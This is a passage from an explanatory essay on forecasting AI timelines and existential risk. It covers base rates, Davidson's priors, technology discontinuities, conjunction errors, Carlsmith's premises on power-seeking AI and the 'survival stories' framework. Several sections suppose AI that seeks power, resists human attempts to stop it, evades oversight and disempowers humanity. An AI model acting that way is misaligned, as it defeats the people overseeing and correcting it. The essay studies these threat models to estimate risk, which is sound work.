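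Comparisons with displaced groups have the opposite tendency. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, though researchers still debate why, and the two groups interbred. The same history of encounters can also support different forecasts. When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about meeting aliens, Hanson proposed previous contacts between peoples as the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky said those contacts had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate that trend to extremely peaceful aliens.

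### The probability of something that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how much a forecaster could say about AGI while knowing almost nothing about AI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and then received only a yearly report on how much effort was going into it and whether AGI existed.

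Davidson started with a question studied by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen on every one of *N* days and nothing else is known about it. Laplace assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value from zero to one was equally likely before any sunrises were observed. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Davidson replaced sunrises with years in which nobody built AGI.

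A more general version starts with a *prior*, which describes what a person believes before seeing the results. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. A Beta(1, *b*) prior gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), so a larger *b* favours smaller chances. Under this prior, the chance of success in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1). Every failed year adds one to *b*. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1), and the chance that the next *m* years all fail is

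(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 years without AGI, so *n* is 70. For the next ten years, *m* is 10. Laplace's assumption corresponds to *b* = 1, which gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12 percent. Davidson's central choice was *b* = 299, which gives 10/379, or about 2.6 percent. The table includes three other values of *b*.

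| *b* | Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 49 | 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 299 | 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With *b* = 1, the forecaster starts by giving AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving in the first decade of research, which is absurd for such an ambitious project, and 70 years of failure then lower the estimate. With *b* = 299, the forecaster expects AGI to take centuries, so 70 years of failure barely change the estimate and the choice of *b* almost determines it. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far was only weak evidence against its arriving soon. In his framework, anyone who gave it less than about a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would probably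 take hundreds or thousands of years.

Laplace's version is also flawed because its result depends on the unit of time, a problem similar to the one in Adams's formula for the phases of history. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99 percent if each trial lasts a month, 91 percent if it lasts a year, and 83 percent if it lasts two years. Davidson avoided this by choosing the prior to match a statement about a fixed period, such as a 25 percent chance within 100 years. In that example, *b* is 299 for yearly trials and has a different value for monthly trials, but the two forecasts are nearly the same.

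He arrived at such statements by comparing AGI with four classes. The one he considered most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered his estimate because he had picked only successes. He also used notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved about one in 170 a year. Developments that transformed work and society were much rarer. He assumed there had been two, which suggested that AGI's chance was at most one in 130 a year. Finally, he checked whether the same method would predict an implausible number of successes each decade if applied to every transformative technology that people were working on in 2020. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

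Davidson's forecast rose when he counted effort instead of years, because research staff and compute were growing so fast that the next 15 years would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. With the central prior, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent based on years, 8 percent based on researchers' work and 15 percent based on compute. Davidson combined these versions, allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent, with plausible values from 1 to 18 percent.

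Moving the assumed start of the effort made less difference. If people began trying to build AGI in 2000, the central figure for yearly trials rises from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably tried to automate their work since then, would cut the figure to 0.2 percent. But technology hardly advanced for most of that time, and when Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the early start gave about 3 percent.

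A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, so its probability is useless. But the same formula also describes a belief about how long developing AGI takes. With *b* = 299, there are even odds that it takes 299 years or less, and that belief doesn't depend on a first trial. Davidson also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. The yearly chances of success in these models started much lower, but within a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This answers the technical objection, though it doesn't help anyone choose *b*.

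### What evidence should change the estimate

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near as capable as AGI. By 2026, it probably makes them too low, given how fast METR's time horizon has grown.

Evidence should raise an estimate more when that evidence is much likelier if the prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that recent progress is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it does not. An initial estimate of 2.6 percent means odds of about 1 to 37. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 37, or about 35 percent. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 12 percent to about 73 percent. If the factor were two instead of 20, the 2.6 percent estimate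 would rise only to about 5 percent. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about how large this factor should be.

The same arithmetic can measure how strong the evidence for an extraordinary claim must be. Karnofsky claimed a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in human history, and looked for the strongest reason to doubt it. If humanity's past and future together contain 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the chance that any one of them is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. He argued for about one in 1,000, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. Raising that to 15 percent takes evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Part of the evidence he offered is that the world economy has grown more in the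 last two centuries than in all earlier history.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If they measure effort in compute, the fast growth of compute has already raised their estimate of the chance of AGI soon. Treating the construction of new data centres as a further reason to expect it would count that growth again.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Base rates may be more useful for the narrower question of whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden jump, which would leave people less time to prepare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured how often other technologies had jumped ahead of their past trends.

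The researchers gathered likely examples, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose a measure for each, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data. They measured the size of each jump by comparing the advance with a straight-line or exponential continuation of the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

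They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a century. Many of these jumps appeared in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes all ten, which range from the Pyramid of Djoser to the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons are one of the clearest cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so even this jump did not appear on every measure.

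On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance each year of a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress, but such jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress. At that yearly rate, a particular measure of AI would have about a 1 percent chance of jumping in the next ten years. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to whether a milestone such as AGI will arrive through a jump, whenever it comes. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

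The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs made no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are not much evidence about AI, and smooth progress can still be very fast.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When two pilots made the first non-stop flight across it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks people could have foreseen the similar jump from missiles in 1957 by comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft. AI might follow this pattern in a job where it is of little use until it becomes reliable enough to work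 alone.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve that fits the earlier warships better. A curve that reaches infinity can fit past data well and still predict badly. This one predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but by many measures shipbuilders took about 40 years to exceed the Great Eastern.

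Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson and taw that people can answer any comparison with another, which he calls *reference class tennis*. He showed how easy this is by suggesting that self-improving AI belongs with the origin of life and the start of human design, and that anyone who expects the future to resemble the past will look far too cautious. If an intelligence explosion happens, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the economy only speeds up, they will compare the change to the start of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare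 the prediction to a failed prophecy.

He accepts that base rates work well when past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The invention of farming and the creation of self-improving AI don't resemble each other that closely. Yudkowsky's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* had already, in 2005, reserved the term "outside view" for cases where someone can look up the last dozen attempts at much the same thing.

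Hanson replied that he had never treated one projection as the end of the discussion. He argued that everyone relies on abstractions and that what matters is how well tested they are. The outside view uses surface features that people know to be useful, while the inside view uses concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" and longer chains of inference. He asked how well other people had done with those concepts. This is a fair demand, because declining to play reference class tennis doesn't make a theory of self-improving AI any better tested. But Yudkowsky also made a good suggestion, which was to list the past events without their labels and see how much can still be inferred from them. Without a label such as "growth mode", the spread of farming is weak evidence about software.

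Kokotajlo, who helped to run the AI Impacts study, objected to the way people used the term "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists the many things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's biological anchors model appeared on his lists of both inside and outside views. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He argued that forecasting research supports the use of reference classes, but that people were using the term to give guesses the authority of that research. He recommended saying "analogy", "trend" or "intuition" instead. He still valued real reference classes and gave Davidson's four as an example.

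### Does extinction by AI have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. They add that this is a matter of degree. No event has a single correct reference class, but the choice hardly matters for a coin toss, might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20 percent, and matters more for political events. They think extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no choice is good enough to produce a number.

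Tetlock has defended using base rates for events that seem unique. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these comparisons are much closer than any available for AI. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but the two argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

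There is no base rate for losing control of superintelligent AI, because people have never tried to control anything more intelligent than themselves. Davidson's reference classes are at least weak evidence about whether anyone will build AGI, though superintelligence is a further step. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a reference class when they compare AI's adoption to that of electricity. Their comparison is easier to defend, since many firms have adopted new technologies before, but it too depends on AI being similar to those technologies in the ways that affect adoption.

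Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Researchers could estimate the frequency of large failures of AI control from small ones in the same way only if they knew how the two frequencies are related, and nobody has established this.

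The lack of a reference class is not evidence for or against extinction. In 1944, no single bomb had destroyed a city. Physicists who thought one could were relying on what they knew about nuclear fission, and they would have been misled if they had relied on the history of explosives instead.

### When to start from a base rate

A forecaster can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient class by writing down the rule for membership before counting successes. The count must include failures, which are harder to find, as Davidson's list of successful research fields shows. Trying several reasonable classes then shows roughly how much the choice matters. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent was wide, but in 2021 it was still evidence against both near-certainty and complete dismissal. When the results range from "this never happens" to "the economy will double in weeks", a forecaster learns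 more by examining how the technology works than by comparing classes.

A base rate can also become outdated when the process behind it changes. At a rate of one in 170 a year, the Navier–Stokes problem had about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved in 2026, but OpenAI's agents solved it that September. A single surprise cannot refute a rate, but this rate was based on the work of human mathematicians before AI could produce major proofs. Superforecasters, who often start from base rates, similarly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The delays in adopting electricity could mislead forecasters in the same way if AI takes over redesigning factories and offices. Those delays will remain a good guide wherever people still have to agree to the changes, pay for them and learn to work with the results.

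## How probable is a conclusion that depends on many steps?

Forecasters who cannot find a good base rate for a claim can instead break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. For a claim with three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the upright bar means "given". The product shrinks quickly. Six steps at 80 percent each give about 26 percent, so a person can find every step of an argument likely and still be right to doubt its conclusion. Even at 90 percent a step, six steps give only 53 percent.

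Each later probability has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, half the students in a class are in the top half for mathematics, and half are in the top half for physics. If 80 percent of the students in the top half for mathematics are also in the top half for physics, then 40 percent of the class is in the top half for both. Multiplying one half by one half would give only 25 percent, because it ignores the connection between the two subjects.

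Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, a principle called the *conjunction rule*. For example, a bank's failure must be at least as likely as the bank failing and its director resigning, because the bank fails in every case where both happen.

### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether professional forecasters obey this rule. They questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent in the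 first group and 0.47 percent in the second. The second figure is more than three times the first, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 30 percent fall in American consumption a 0.22 percent chance, but they gave such a fall together with a dramatic price rise a 0.36 percent chance. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students judged an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people to be more likely than a flood anywhere in North America that drowned as many.

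The added detail in each case supplies a cause, which makes the outcome easier to believe. The forecasters' answers are partly defensible, because those who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may have overlooked. If so, they were right to raise their estimates. But that route also makes a break more likely overall, so the people who estimated the break alone set their figure too low. An outcome combined with a particular cause can't be more probable than the outcome alone.

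Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the biases reported in research of this kind were not really biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies as well as probabilities. Their earlier experiments support both sides to some extent. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked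 about numbers of men out of 100, only 25 percent did. The share fell to 11 percent among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. People make the error much less often when they estimate the parts separately, which is a good argument for breaking a forecast into steps.

### Scenarios and their defence

Yudkowsky applied the 1982 result to predictions about technology in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He warned that futurists could produce detailed histories of the future that seem far more plausible than they are, and that readers could accept many unsupported claims because a few strong ones came with them. *AI 2027* is open to this worry. For example, in its story China steals an advanced AI model from the leading American company. Each such event makes the scenario more gripping but lowers the chance that the whole story will come true.

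The scenario has a reasonable defence. Writing a complete, concrete story made its writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and it gave critics specific claims to check, many of which people have since graded. The writers also presented the story as the path that seemed most likely to them, without claiming that every detail would occur.

The most likely scenario can still be very unlikely. Suppose a scenario depends on ten independent events, each with two possible outcomes, and the author always picks the outcome with a 60 percent chance. The whole scenario then has a 0.6 percent chance of coming true, but each of the other 1,023 possible scenarios is even less likely. The author should expect about six of the ten choices to be right, so it is unfair to dismiss a scenario because some details turn out wrong. But a reader who remembers one vivid scenario and none of the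 alternatives will probably overestimate its chance of coming true.

The ending of a scenario can be much more probable than the story that leads to it. Superintelligence, for example, could arrive whether or not anyone steals a model. The story doesn't show how likely the ending is, because that also depends on all the other paths to it. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but very misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. They noted that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

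### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the danger of AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance by 2070 of an *existential catastrophe*, which he defined loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith was concerned with AI that has three properties: it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands what it could gain from having power over people. He argued that such AI would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He also argued that people could then face something that, unlike a nuclear accident, actively resists their attempts to stop it.

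Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training against power-seeking may work well |
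| Some of this AI seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may make people act in time |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | People may still regain control |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI may create a good future |

The fifth premise covers the huge gap between $1 trillion of damage and the end of human control. Carlsmith pointed out how far apart these are, since $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected failures of this kind to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. But he thought that competition could push less careful companies and governments to keep using dangerous AI.

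He put little weight on the exact result. With his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Fairly small changes in the premises could produce such an increase. If the first five figures rise to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the product doubles, though none of them has risen by more than 12 percentage points.

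By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so someone might now consider the first two premises almost certain. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives the conclusion a probability of about 10 percent. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well people would respond to failures.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

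Yudkowsky had warned that detail makes stories too persuasive, but he later warned that breaking a claim into steps can make it look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticised an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each, which works out to about 1.6 percent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but bets on prediction markets implied 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

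One surprising result doesn't refute a forecast of 2 percent, but the gap between 25 and 74 percent suggests what went wrong. According to Yudkowsky, people tend to judge a late stage by what they believe now, when they should imagine what they would have learned if every earlier stage had succeeded. He says they also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding more stages.

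A simple example shows the effect of the first mistake. Suppose a candidate has a 10 percent chance of being strong and a 90 percent chance of being weak. Strong candidates pass each stage with 90 percent probability, and weak ones with 45 percent. The chance of passing the first stage is about 50 percent, as in Silver's list, but the chance of passing all six is about 6 percent, nearly four times his figure. Anyone who has passed four stages is probably strong, so the chance of passing the last two has risen to 59 percent.

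Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought Carlsmith had made the same mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will choose about 50 percent for each step. Three steps then give about 12.5 percent and six give about 1.6 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He had already restated his argument with three premises, and Soares gave his own figures for them.

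| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
| AI disempowers humanity and causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times as high. Their disagreement about when people can build such AI accounts for a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.7 for how difficult it is to make safe and almost five for whether people could prevent a catastrophe. The two men may both be wrong, but readers can see from this breakdown which disagreement matters most, which they couldn't tell from the totals of 5 and 77 percent alone.

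Carlsmith got about 5 percent from both versions. If the drift towards 50 percent had affected his estimates, the shorter version should have given a much higher figure. This is only weak evidence against Soares's charge, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares's own figures for the six premises multiply to 69 percent, eight points below his answer for three. He had guessed in advance that this would happen, but still did not avoid it.

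In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some conclusions do require many things to happen. To estimate the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. When several steps depend on a common cause, he recommended making that cause a premise, such as "Trump is a very effective campaigner". He acknowledged that a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises were false, for example if people released dangerous AI by accident, which makes his estimate a lower bound. But he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk, because nearly every story of AI taking over includes most of his premises.

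Soares also showed that the choice of what to break into steps can favour either side. He imagined someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Giving these conditions moderate-sounding probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent produces a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether survival needs all three, since researchers might, for instance, solve an easy problem in ten years. Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's framing led people to low estimates because it asked about avoiding a catastrophe rather than what it would take to reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely.

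"Fallacy" is too strong a word for the method itself, because the multiplication rule is true and the mistakes come from the figures people put into it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely broke questions into parts. Yudkowsky recommends never doing so, but estimating the conclusion directly leaves the same correlations and alternative routes unexamined.

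### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a *technical plateau*), or humanity might ban the research (a *cultural plateau*). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (*alignment*), or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to do so (*oversight*). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the philosophers multiply the chances of failure to estimate the probability of destruction.

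The table gives their results for several imaginary people. Each percentage under a story is the chance that the story succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
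| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story faces serious difficulties, so the risk is at least about 5 percent. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance, that leaves a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, they must then give alignment or oversight more than a 75 percent chance of working.

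These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. His estimate covers the period up to 2070, while the philosophers consider a few thousand years. They also count as destruction both near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

The philosophers think their method moves the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. Nordmann's objection to a similar move by Bostrom has less force here, because the philosophers give reasons to doubt each story instead of relying on the lack of a proof that AI is safe. But a sceptic can fairly answer that the reasons vary in strength, and that the table shows only what follows from percentages someone chose.

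Another weakness, which Leonard Dung points out in a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, is that the four stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives. For example, many superhuman AI systems might have goals that conflict with human ones, but each might stop the others from taking control. AI would then be extremely powerful, unaligned, and not overseen by people in any ordinary sense. A forecaster who leaves out such futures will overestimate the risk. Adding an "everything else" category doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the chance of futures they haven't thought of.

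Dung concludes that the philosophers' method gives an upper bound on the risk, and that Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because Carlsmith may have missed some routes to catastrophe. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check, but the results are true bounds only if all the individual probabilities are right. If Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment is too high, the real risk could be lower than his "lower bound".

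In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add competing AI systems as a fifth story. If that story had a 20 percent chance of success, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to 5 percent. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They think it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The comparison is not very convincing, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but have no experience of surviving superhuman AI.

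The survival method can also underestimate the risk, for the reason that Yudkowsky gave. If AI has goals that conflict with human ones, it may try to evade oversight, so oversight is more likely to fail if alignment has failed. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50 percent chance of working overall, but should give it only 20 percent if alignment has failed. The risk then rises from 6.25 to 10 percent. Missing survival stories make the risk estimate too high, while neglecting correlations like this one makes it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

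### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord and Sandberg, whose work on other questions came up earlier, examined that assumption with the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand. They were interested in reports that give a disaster a tiny probability, such as studies of whether experiments at particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

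P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. This is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, so it accounts for nearly all of the total risk.

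The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. The flaw could be in the general theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. If the theory has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the model 95 percent and the calculation 99 percent, the chance that at least one of them is flawed is about 7 percent.

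Even simple calculations often go wrong. A check of papers sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results. *AI Survival Stories* also contains two errors. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives each of the four stories a 5 to 25 percent chance should put the risk at 24 to 81 percent. But if each story has a 75 percent chance of failing, the risk is 32 percent, not 24. In the preprint, they also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction, while their estimates of the chance of survival differ by a factor of about three. Neither error affects the main argument.

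The formula greatly changes the estimate of the strong optimist, whose four layers of safety leave a risk of one in 10,000. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that this reasoning is flawed, perhaps because one cause could defeat several layers at once, and that the risk would then be 10 percent. The total is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.5 percent. That is roughly 50 times the original figure, and 98 percent of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed. Adding a fifth layer to the same calculation would hardly reduce the total, so the optimist would do better to check whether the layers can fail together.

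The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. If an argument implies a 95 percent risk but has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is flawed, the overall risk falls to 78 percent. Moderate estimates change much less. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 5 percent rises only to 6 percent.

The hardest figure to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A flaw in an argument that AI is safe doesn't show that AI is dangerous, so people have to use the risk they would have estimated without the argument. For particle accelerators, that estimate might be tiny. For AI, people disagree about it almost as much as about the original question.

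A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the uncertainty if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. Arguments about AI are rarely that independent, because the people who make them often read the same work and discuss it with each other. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about these questions, many of them friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about AI. He also suspected that visions of the future like his own usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody who discussed them had considered. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but found it difficult.

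## How can the disputed premises be tested sooner?

Carlsmith's doubts about his circle of friends suggest that people who worry about AI should work with people who don't. Both groups can't find out now whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they can look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger disagreement. The most useful cruxes are questions someone can answer within a few years.

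If AI is going to cause an intelligence explosion, it should noticeably speed up AI research before the explosion begins. To test this, the two sides need a question with a date, a threshold and a judge. For example, they could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator with access to a leading company's records will report that the company's AI research is progressing at least three times as fast as in 2024. Each side then says how likely it thinks a yes is, and how much a yes or a no would change its estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. If neither answer would change anyone's estimate, the question is a poor test.

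### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, using a method called *adversarial collaboration*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven were sceptics and eleven were concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped to find them.

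The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views before the two looked for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would therefore not count.

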